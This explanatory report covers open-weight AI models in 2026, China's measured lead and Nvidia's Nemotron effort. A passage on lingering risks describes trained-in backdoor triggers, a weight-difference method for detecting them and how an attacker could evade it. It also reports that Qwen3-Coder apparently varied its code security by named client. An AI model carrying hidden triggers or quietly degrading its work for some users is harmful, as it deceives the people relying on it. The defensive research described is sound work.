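# Nvidia as a Western counterweight to Chinese open-weight AI in 2026

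## What is an open-weight model, and why does its country of origin matter?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify under a licence. By early 2026 the most capable and most used open-weight models came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, while the leading American companies kept their best models closed and sold access to them. In March 2026 Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip sales, released an open-weight model called Nemotron 3 Super, and WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open models. Commentators presented the release and the planned spending as the American or Western answer to China.

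How much a freely downloadable model's country of origin matters depends on what the file contains and what its users still need from the developer.

### What the file contains

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. It works in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. Given a string of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the string and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of its network acts on the next.

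The model's parameters start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and compares its prediction for each token with the actual next token. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

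Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular use. A hospital might take a general model and train it further on radiological images. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters as the original training but needs far less data and computing. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Training one model on the outputs of another is known as distillation. Anyone who has a model's file therefore already has the product of the expensive training and can alter the model cheaply.

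The hardware needed to run an open-weight model depends on the model's size. The weights of a large model can fill several hundred gigabytes, according to the newsletter article *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, and some are now much bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (The Wire China, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and running it requires a rack of data-centre hardware. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 0.6 billion parameters, and models of about that size can run on a phone.

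### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service. A customer sends text and gets text back, and the weights never leave the owner's control. Some owners let customers fine-tune a closed model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but the owner keeps the altered copy too.

DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step, is open-weight. In January 2025, the company published the weights under the MIT License, a very permissive software licence, along with a technical report, but not the training data.

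A fully open model comes with its training data and training recipe as well. The standard example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that includes the data, the code, the training logs and copies of the model saved at each stage. An outsider with enough chips could retrace the whole training process, or search the data for the source of a particular behavior.

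People often call all downloadable models "open source". *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) explains that many developers object because they reserve the term for models whose training data is public. Licences also differ. Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence requires businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. Meta's licence for its Llama models is more restrictive.

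### What a downloader can do

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it privately. For a hospital or a ministry, this may be the whole appeal, since patient files or classified papers never go to an outside company. They can also change the model, for instance by fine-tuning it for legal drafting or for a language that the big developers neglect. But a malicious user can also remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

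Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it. The owner of a closed service can retire a model or cut off a customer, or a whole country. An open-weight developer can delete its model's page, and hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can take down their copies, but neither can delete the copies on other people's disks. The drawback is that when the developer finds a flaw and publishes a fix, no one has to install it.

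*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) relays an argument by two Chinese scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, about China's own exposure to foreign closed models. Data leaves the country, nobody can inspect the model, and the owner can end the service at any time. Switching to a domestic closed model addresses the first two problems, but only having the weights addresses all three. The argument applies equally to a European ministry considering an American service.

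Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, for example through DeepSeek's app or by renting access from Alibaba's cloud. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Chinese company then controls those users' data, which may travel to China, where the government could access it. Running the weights locally, or on a cloud provider the user trusts, removes most of that risk. Other concerns about Chinese AI are harder to resolve by downloading the model.

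### Which worries survive the download

A backdoor is a flaw planted during training that makes a model misbehave when the input contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model appears normal. Running the model on one's own machine doesn't remove the backdoor, because it is in the weights. People usually search for backdoors by running the model repeatedly on guessed inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a shortcut that compares a suspect fine-tuned model with a trusted reference and computes a score for each token from the difference. The top-scoring token, out of tens of thousands, is often part of the trigger. But an attacker who knows the method can train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. The method also requires a trusted reference, which a user has when checking a stranger's modification of a well-known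 model, but probably lacks when the original developer is the suspect.

As of December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. This is only mildly reassuring, because backdoors are so hard to find. American weights are no easier to inspect than Chinese ones, so the case for treating them differently rests on who might pressure the developer rather than on anything visible in the file.

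The evidence for **political censorship** is much better. Chinese rules restrict what a model on sale in China may produce, and developers train their models to comply. CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, cites research on locally run DeepSeek-R1 weights that found censorship in the model itself, not just in DeepSeek's app. It is less clear how much of this censorship a foreign user would notice. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

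Censorship remains in a model after it is downloaded, but users can modify the model to remove it. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in one of Alibaba's Qwen models and then released a version without it, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Derivative models, which are made by modifying or building on a published model, may also lose the censorship in the process. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a test question about Uyghur detention camps. A DeepSeek model's answer denied there was any evidence of them, while the answer from a model distilled from it said the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

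However, users can only correct defects they know about, and some are harder to notice than a refusal to discuss the camps. A second company, Hirundo, reported in October that the security of code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed depending on the client named in the developer's instructions. This problem would remain if the model ran on a private machine. Both companies publish modified versions of Qwen, so they have an interest in finding faults with the original, and by 1 November no independent group had repeated either measurement.

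**Technical standards.** Zhang, the legal scholar, argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Cheung and Wang translate the phrase for this as "using technology to carry rules". Running a private copy would not prevent this, since the effect would come from people building on the model, wherever they run it. But this is the vaguest of the worries. Using the weights does not oblige anyone to follow Chinese norms, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are released under the MIT and Apache licences, both American in origin. If standards do spread this way, it is presumably through the tools, cloud contracts and training programmes around the models. Zhang's article offers little evidence that this happens, though it is good evidence that some people in China hope it will.

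A downloaded model keeps working, but newer models will surpass it. A company that has built its products on Qwen will want the next version, and if Alibaba sells that version only as a service, the company must either pay for access or redo its fine-tuning and testing on another model. It can keep using the weights it already has while it decides.

China could restrict the release of its open-weight models. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this as a sign that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Cheung and Wang report that the Ministry of Commerce had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limits on the most advanced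 models. One Chinese scholar has proposed requiring only a regulatory filing for basic models, applying a security assessment and export controls to frontier models, and in principle keeping the most sensitive models unpublished.

American developers can also change their minds. Meta led the field in open models with Llama until its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signalled that future models might not be fully open, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Choosing a Western model still leaves users dependent on its developer, but it changes who that developer is and whether the users' own government has any influence over it.

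Engineers can tune a model and its software to run faster on one make of chip than another, and once a model's weights are public, Chinese chipmakers can optimise their products for it directly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that Chinese products were rapidly dismantling the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software layer through which most AI developers program its chips. He also conceded that it takes four chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to match one of Nvidia's. This affects only price and speed for a single user with a private copy, but it matters more to governments. If the most popular open models come to run best on Huawei chips, US limits on chip exports will be somewhat less effective and Nvidia will lose customers.

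### Nvidia and Nemotron

This last worry is why Nvidia is involved. It makes the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which most developers outside China train and run their models, so its business rises and falls with theirs. When DeepSeek's R1 raised the possibility in January 2025 that a strong model might need less hardware than investors had assumed, Nvidia's shares had what Meinhardt and colleagues call the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

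Nvidia also makes its own family of open language models, Nemotron, which dates from November 2023. Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, Nvidia does not depend on selling access to models, so it can give them away without undercutting its main business. According to The Decoder, Nvidia optimises its open models for its own hardware, which helps keep their users on Nvidia chips.

The main events, in order:

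- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **29 April 2025:** Alibaba releases the first Qwen3 models.
- **July 2025:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2. The White House publishes an AI Action Plan that treats open-weight models as a strategic asset.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- **March 2026:** Nvidia releases Nemotron 3 Super, and WIRED reports the $26 billion plan.
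- **April 2026:** CAISI tests DeepSeek V4, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- **16 June 2026:** Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at that date according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
- **16 July 2026:** Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3. The weights follow on 27 July.
- **Late July 2026:** Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies publish a letter in favour of a strong American open-weight ecosystem. Fortune (2026) covered it on 24 July, though Just Security (2026) dates it to 27 July.
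- **1 December 2026:** Nvidia announces the Nemotron 4 family, with the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027.

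## What gap had opened in open-weight AI by early 2026?

When Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, Chinese companies had led in open-weight models for eight to fifteen months, depending on the measure. Over the same period Meta, until then the main American supplier of open models, had fallen behind and begun to consider selling access to its next model instead of releasing it openly. The case for Nvidia as a counterweight rested on both developments. Both are well documented, but the size of the Chinese lead varies widely with the measure used, and American companies were still releasing open models.

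### How the lead passed to China

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) divides the history of open language models into three periods. Its data come from the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which campaigns for more American open models and tracks how often people download and modify existing ones. Mistral, a French company, led in late 2023, and its models were the base for 57% of new derivative models on Hugging Face that December. Meta took over in 2024 with Llama 3 and 3.1, which came in a range of sizes under a fairly permissive licence. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024.

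Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, started to draw developers away from Llama. In December, DeepSeek's V3 became the highest-rated open model on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it is much cheaper to run than its size suggests. R1, which made DeepSeek famous a month later, has the same design.

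Chinese developers also loosened their licences. Alibaba had restricted the use of some Qwen2.5 models, and DeepSeek's original terms for V3 limited large-scale commercial use. R1 and Qwen3 had no such limits. After R1, companies that had kept their models closed began releasing open ones. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

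Alibaba and DeepSeek work very differently. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family, with special versions for code, mathematics and images. DeepSeek concentrates on one large model at a time. Three start-ups followed them in 2025:

- Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters (32 billion active) that it built mainly for coding and for operating other software.
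- Z.ai released the GLM-4.5 models. It is an offshoot of Tsinghua University, and the US government had put it on an export blacklist that January.
- MiniMax released its M2 model. Former engineers of the surveillance company SenseTime founded the company in 2021, and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, as Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports.

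All three scored well on benchmarks, but Lambert and Brand found that they had only a fraction of the leaders' downloads.

### Benchmark scores

On Arena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, it should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their matchups.

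In Meinhardt and colleagues' list of the 25 highest-rated open models on 4 December 2025, 22 Chinese models ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The 22 came from only five labs, and many were successive versions of the same model. The top model, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, had a rating of 1442 against 1368 for gpt-oss-120b. Under the rating formula, that 74-point lead means voters would prefer GLM-4.6's answer to gpt-oss-120b's about 60% of the time.

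The American model did better on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks that the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles. In the same list, gpt-oss-120b scored 59, ahead of GLM-4.6 at 56 and behind only Kimi K2 Thinking at 66 and two versions of Qwen3 at 62. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, also puts it slightly behind MiniMax M2 and describes it as close to retaking the lead for the United States. Arena voters judge how good a conversation is, while the index consists mostly of problems with right answers, so a company choosing a model to write code might reasonably have cared more about the index.

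Neither measure is very reliable. Developers can tune models to please Arena's voters and train them for well-known benchmarks. The Decoder noted in March 2026 that newer benchmarks repeatedly showed Chinese models further behind the best Western models, which were closed, than older benchmarks did. Luong reports that Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 tied at the top of a later version of the Intelligence Index, whose scores are not comparable with those above. Both scored 47, and Kimi cost a quarter as much per token. Luong writes that the closed American models were still slightly ahead by most other measures.

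### Downloads

Hugging Face publishes how often people download each model, and several teams have used its data to compare countries. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 leading language models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's complete internal records, which also cover image, speech and video models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives another set of figures from that study. Hugging Face published China's share in March 2026, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the corresponding American share.

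| Count | What it includes | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% (1.15 billion) | 36% (723 million) |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from its own site | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | All types of model created in the period | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
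| The Decoder | Popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |

China leads in every row, but the margin ranges from 1.3 to 20 percentage points. The figures in the third row are low mainly because Longpre and colleagues credit downloads to whoever uploaded the file. Volunteers repackage popular models, for example by compressing them to fit on a laptop, and upload the result under their own names. More than half of downloads are therefore credited to individuals or to online groups with no particular country, even when the underlying model is Qwen or Llama. The individuals' share is much smaller in The Decoder's figures, presumably because that count credits the developer of the original model. Crediting the original developer is a better way to measure whose models people rely on, which favours the larger estimates of China's lead.

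The absolute numbers are even less reliable than the shares. AI World, a site that charts data about AI, counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand counted 476 million for all Llama models over more than two years.

By Lambert and Brand's count, China overtook the United States in downloads in late July 2025, and Qwen accounts for most of its lead. Qwen had 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads. The other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, far fewer than the Americans. Qwen's total depends heavily on small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

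Small models get the most automated downloads, which inflate their download counts. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests the file, and many companies have software that fetches a small model again for every test. Longpre and colleagues limit the problem by counting each user at most once a day and ignoring models more than a year old. Lambert and Brand could only filter out abnormal spikes, and only in their data up to July 2025.

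Download counts also miss a lot of use. A bank can download a model once and run it for years on its own servers. Cloud companies keep copies and serve them to thousands of customers, and some users get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. The totals don't show where users are, either. According to Hugging Face, models typically get the most use in the region where they were developed, so part of the Chinese lead probably reflects the growth of AI in China rather than a loss of users in the West.

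### Derivative models

Making a derivative takes more commitment than downloading a file. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies that were only repackaged. By this measure, Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Qwen alone had 69% in February, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5, and Llama had 11%.

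Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined.

These counts depend on people labelling their uploads correctly, and they leave out the many companies, some of them American, that never publish their modified models. Interconnects reports, for example, that Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built its Composer model on a large Chinese one. Luong cites a venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz whose rough guess was that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure is hard to believe unless it covers only start-ups that build on open models. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Western industry had not widely adopted Chinese models and was moving towards closed ones.

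### Tokens

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to several hundred open and closed models from a single account. Its records show how much text each model processes, which reflects actual use more closely than download counts do.

Lambert and Brand obtained monthly token usage figures for the ten most-used open models. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model remained in the top ten.

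Closed models processed about 70% of the tokens in roughly a year of OpenRouter traffic up to November 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). Chinese open models averaged 13%, although they came close to 30% in some weeks, and open models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7%. DeepSeek was the most popular open developer, with 14.4 trillion tokens, more than Qwen, Llama and Mistral put together. Qwen, which dominated downloads, was a distant second. Developers download Qwen's small models to run themselves, and pay a service to run DeepSeek's large ones.

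OpenRouter's users switch models easily. The phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model had 27.2% of the top-ten tokens. *State of AI*, which was partly written by OpenRouter employees, treats the service's traffic as representative. Longpre and colleagues decided against relying on it because it covers a limited selection of users and models and favours models that are hard to reach elsewhere. OpenRouter has no record of usage when a company buys Claude directly from Anthropic or runs Llama in its own data centre.

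Scientific papers offer a further check, since researchers usually name the models they use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), with data extending into 2026, examined papers that used only one family of models. Among those that used an open-weight family, 60.5% used a Chinese one and about half used Qwen. Of all the single-family papers, open-weight or not, 1.9% used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss.

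All of these measures have serious flaws, but the flaws differ, so automated downloads, OpenRouter's customers and academic authors are unlikely to all exaggerate China's position by accident. China's lead in open models was real by late 2025, though it was much smaller on benchmarks than among people who modify open models, where it was large. Chinese open models probably still made up a minority of all AI use in the West.

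### Why Chinese companies published their weights

Alibaba's motive is the clearest. It runs China's largest cloud business, and companies that build on Qwen are natural customers for its servers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba customers across South-East Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and have worked with other companies' infrastructure instead. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. Meinhardt and colleagues, who describe these strategies, doubt that anyone yet knows how much money they will make.

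A popular free model also advertises the start-up that made it. Luong argues that this helps companies like Moonshot and MiniMax recruit staff, raise money and find customers. They may also lose less revenue by publishing their models than an American company would, since Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. Once DeepSeek and Alibaba were offering strong models for free, rivals had less to gain from keeping theirs closed.

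Chinese developers spend less on their models than American developers do, and a common explanation for why they give the models away is that doing so therefore costs them little. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists this first among the possible reasons and cites DeepSeek's disclosure that R1 cost $294,000 to train. That figure covers only the final stage, in which DeepSeek taught its existing V3 model to reason. It excludes the cost of V3 itself, salaries and failed experiments, so comparing it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading American model costs wrongly suggests that Chinese developers spend a thousand times less.

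American export controls probably also pushed Chinese companies towards open weights. A company that is short of advanced chips can't serve the whole world from its own data centres, but if it publishes the weights, others can run the model on theirs. It also benefits when others improve on its work. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of R1 on top of Qwen and Llama, and ByteDance built a video-captioning model on Qwen that was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it out of necessity.

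Researchers disagree about how much credit the Chinese government deserves for the country's open models. It has promoted open-source technology since at least its 2017 plan for AI, partly to reduce China's dependence on foreign software. Luong describes a state-directed effort in which several local governments have put millions into open-source AI and some provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Meinhardt and colleagues think the state helped more indirectly, by training the engineers and creating favourable conditions, and mostly did not pay companies to release open models. Their best evidence is DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and seems to have had little or no direct state support before V3 made it well known. Since DeepSeek also did more than any other company to make open releases the norm, the indirect account looks closer to the truth.

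### The American retreat

Meta launched Llama in February 2023, and for two years it was the obvious choice for Western developers who wanted an open model. Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that opening the weights set Meta apart from OpenAI and Google and gave it influence over the field, even though its rivals earned more by selling access. Meta's main business is advertising, so it had no model sales to protect.

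Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, and disappointed. Meta responded by reorganising its AI work. It spent heavily on a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI to lead it. In July Zuckerberg set out the division's aims in an essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he warned of new safety risks and promised that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source".

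Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that Zuckerberg acknowledged a possible shift on an earnings call the same day but played it down. He argued that Meta had always published some models and kept others closed. His other reason, according to a summary of the Engadget story, was that models were becoming too large for many outsiders to use. That is true of individuals with a laptop, but it is a weak argument for keeping a model closed because cloud companies can run large models for everyone else, as they were already doing with DeepSeek's.

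A commercial motive emerged in December 2025. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited people familiar with the company who expected its next model, code-named Avocado, to be a paid product and possibly closed. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* adds that support for openness inside Meta had faded after Llama 4's poor reception. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the safety concern may also have been sincere. But Meta had published its weights when it was catching up and had nothing to sell, and it grew more cautious about openness as it spent more on its models and looked for ways to recover the money.

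OpenAI moved slightly in the other direction in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Critics mainly objected that gpt-oss was much weaker than the models OpenAI sold, a point The Decoder repeated in March 2026. OpenAI also didn't release the training data, so gpt-oss is not fully open.

Many developers wanted gpt-oss anyway. Large models tend to get fewer downloads than small ones, so Lambert and Brand devised a fairer comparison, the Relative Adoption Metric. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age, so a score of 1 means a model is just keeping pace with the top ten in its class. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, which belong to a bigger size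 class, never reached 1. The gpt-oss-120b score is inflated because few developers had released popular models that large. Even so, by the end of 2025 the two gpt-oss models were getting about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models combined, according to Interconnects.

**Google** has published open models under the name Gemma since February 2024, alongside its closed Gemini models, and released Gemma 3 in March 2025. Gemma is mostly meant for running on modest hardware and never competed with DeepSeek's largest models. Its share of new derivatives stayed at about 10%, roughly the same as Llama's.

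Anthropic had released no open models. Luong explains that closed companies keep their weights private to protect their commercial advantage. Each new model requires an enormous investment, and the resulting advantage lies partly in trade secrets about data and training methods.

Several smaller American developers also published their models. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia led this group with 30.7 million downloads, followed by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind Olmo, with 14.8 million and IBM's Granite models with 8.6 million. Lambert and Brand compare the newer American developers' combined total of about 56 million with Qwen's 942 million. This is a little unfair because Qwen's total goes back to 2023, but Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone, so the Americans would still be far behind if both totals covered the same period.

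### What was missing

American developers had released more open models than Chinese developers, so the gap was not in quantity. Luong, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counts 622 American open models and 337 Chinese ones by the end of 2025, although the Chinese total had grown tenfold in three years. The gap affected only people who needed the weights, because companies willing to rent a model could choose from several American ones that were better than anything China had published.

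Anyone who needed the weights but wanted to avoid Chinese models had to compromise. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models was strong for its size, but OpenAI offered nothing bigger. Gemma was small. Olmo was fully open, but its largest version had only 32 billion parameters. Mistral Large 3, from France, was only 13 points behind the leader on Arena in December 2025, but it scored 40 on the Intelligence Index when the best Chinese model scored 66. DeepSeek accounted for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. The main American option at that size was the largest version of Llama 3.1, from July 2024.

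Alibaba offered a full range of model sizes under one permissive licence and released a new generation every few months. That regularity matters to developers who fine-tune a model, because they spend time learning its quirks and want to know that a better version is coming. Interconnects found in early 2026 that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family, although Meta had stopped updating it. This suggests that many Western developers were staying with an ageing model because they saw no convincing successor, though the figure may also partly reflect automated downloads, which old models tend to accumulate.

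So the West lacked an open model family that was competitive at large sizes, available in small ones and backed by a company committed to continuing it. There was some demand for one. Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that Western organisations were increasingly looking for commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in encouraging this demand, but the quick uptake of gpt-oss also suggests that the demand existed.

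### What has changed since

Meta returned to open models in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its closed Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed its standard Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on Llama's. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026). In an accompanying essay, published about a year after the one that had urged caution, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Google has become a more popular source of open models than Meta. Its models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 by mid-August, compared with 227 million for Meta's (Fortune, 2026).

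It has become less certain that Chinese developers will keep releasing open-weight models. Several people left Alibaba's Qwen team early in the year. The Chinese government has also talked with developers about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including some not yet released, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). Moonshot nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. Cheung and Wang report that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed it.

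Already in 2025, Alibaba did not release the weights of its best model, Qwen3-Max, even as its smaller models were becoming dominant on Hugging Face. Like Google, it gives away models that attract developers and charges for its most capable one.

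## How did commentators in March 2026 make the case for Nvidia?

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super on 11 March 2026. The same day, WIRED reported the $26 billion plan, which it had found in a filing with the US financial regulator, and said Nvidia could supply a US-made alternative to the Chinese models. Nvidia executives confirmed the plan to WIRED, according to The Decoder. Other writers soon made a similar case. The news site Decrypt ran the headline "America's Answer to Qwen?" On 12 March, the analyst Larry Dignan called Nvidia "the champion of US open-source models" in Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron*.

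The following week Nvidia held GTC, its annual conference, in San Jose. On 16 March it announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of eight AI companies that would work with it on open models. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, straight after the keynote. In the interview, published as *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Thompson put the case for Nvidia to Huang, who was noticeably less enthusiastic about it than the press had been.

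### The argument

Taken together, these writers argued that Chinese developers lead in open models, that American companies have withdrawn, and that Nvidia will take their place because it has the money, skill and incentive to do so. None of them set out the whole argument in order.

Nobody seriously disputed China's lead. Dignan wrote that China dominated open-source models, and Huang told Thompson that DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen were all "really good" and had made original contributions to model design.

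American companies had pulled back from open models, but less than some writers implied. Dignan wrote that Meta had "all but" abandoned Llama, which left Nvidia as the main American developer of open models, with IBM's Granite as a lesser one. Thompson's only example was also Meta, and neither writer mentioned OpenAI's popular gpt-oss models. DeepLearning.AI's *Open-Source Speed Demon* went further and described Nemotron 3 Super as the first leading open-weight model from the United States since Llama 4. That claim is hard to reconcile with Llama 4's poor reception and the high benchmark scores of gpt-oss-120b. A more defensible claim would have been that no American company was committed to a continuing family of large open models.

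The plan's size, $26 billion, impressed people most. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, welcomed the plan on the day of the report, saying "this would be excellent", according to Benzinga. Early accounts differed on the period it covered. The Decoder and Benzinga reported five years, but Malik (2026), in *Nvidia Confirms Building AI Models That Compete With Its Own Biggest Customers*, reported four.

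The money mattered because few other companies had a reason to spend on this scale. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report* who also worked on the Olmo models, made this point in *Interconnects* on 16 March. He wrote that most companies that release open models do so out of hope, principle or generosity, and that very few have "a real monetary reason". He thought the usual business strategy, giving away one product to increase demand for another, was hard to sustain once competing properly cost billions of dollars.

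Nvidia looked like an exception, since anyone who runs a model needs chips. Dignan gave the fullest account of its incentive that month. If American companies had only expensive closed models to choose from, they would adopt AI more slowly. They could turn to Chinese open models instead, but Nvidia warned in its annual report that the US government was considering restrictions on the company's support for software built on them. Dignan therefore saw Nemotron partly as insurance, because Nvidia's customers would still have an open model to run if Washington restricted Chinese ones.

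There was also good evidence of Nvidia's skill. The Decoder reported that the company had already completed the main training stage of a 550-billion-parameter model. More than 500 people worked on Nemotron, according to the chapter list of Lambert's February interview with Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's head of applied deep learning research.

These points make a strong case that Nvidia would keep publishing good open models. They don't establish how those models would compare with Chinese ones, or whether anyone would switch to them.

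### Three meanings of "fill the gap"

Commentators who said that Nvidia would fill the gap could mean any of three things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. An American option exists.
2. The American option is as good as the Chinese models.
3. Developers choose it over the Chinese models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had already shown that an American option existed when Nvidia published the weights of Nemotron 3 Super, a model of about the same size. Nemotron's clearest advantage over gpt-oss was openness. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#20)*, made Nemotron one of their picks of the month and noted that Nvidia had released the vast majority of its training data, whereas OpenAI had released none. They also called it "mid-sized". DeepSeek and Moonshot were publishing models five to eight times as large, and Nvidia had not yet released its 550-billion-parameter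 model. So in March there was still no new American open model at those larger sizes, where the choice was poorest.

Writers were vaguer about whether Nemotron was as good as the Chinese models. Dignan wrote that the benchmarks made it clear that Nemotron's competitors were Chinese models, which leaves open whether it outperformed them. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the model was the fastest in its size class. Speed is an advantage, especially for AI agents, which generate a lot of text while carrying out long tasks on their own, but a fast model can still give worse answers.

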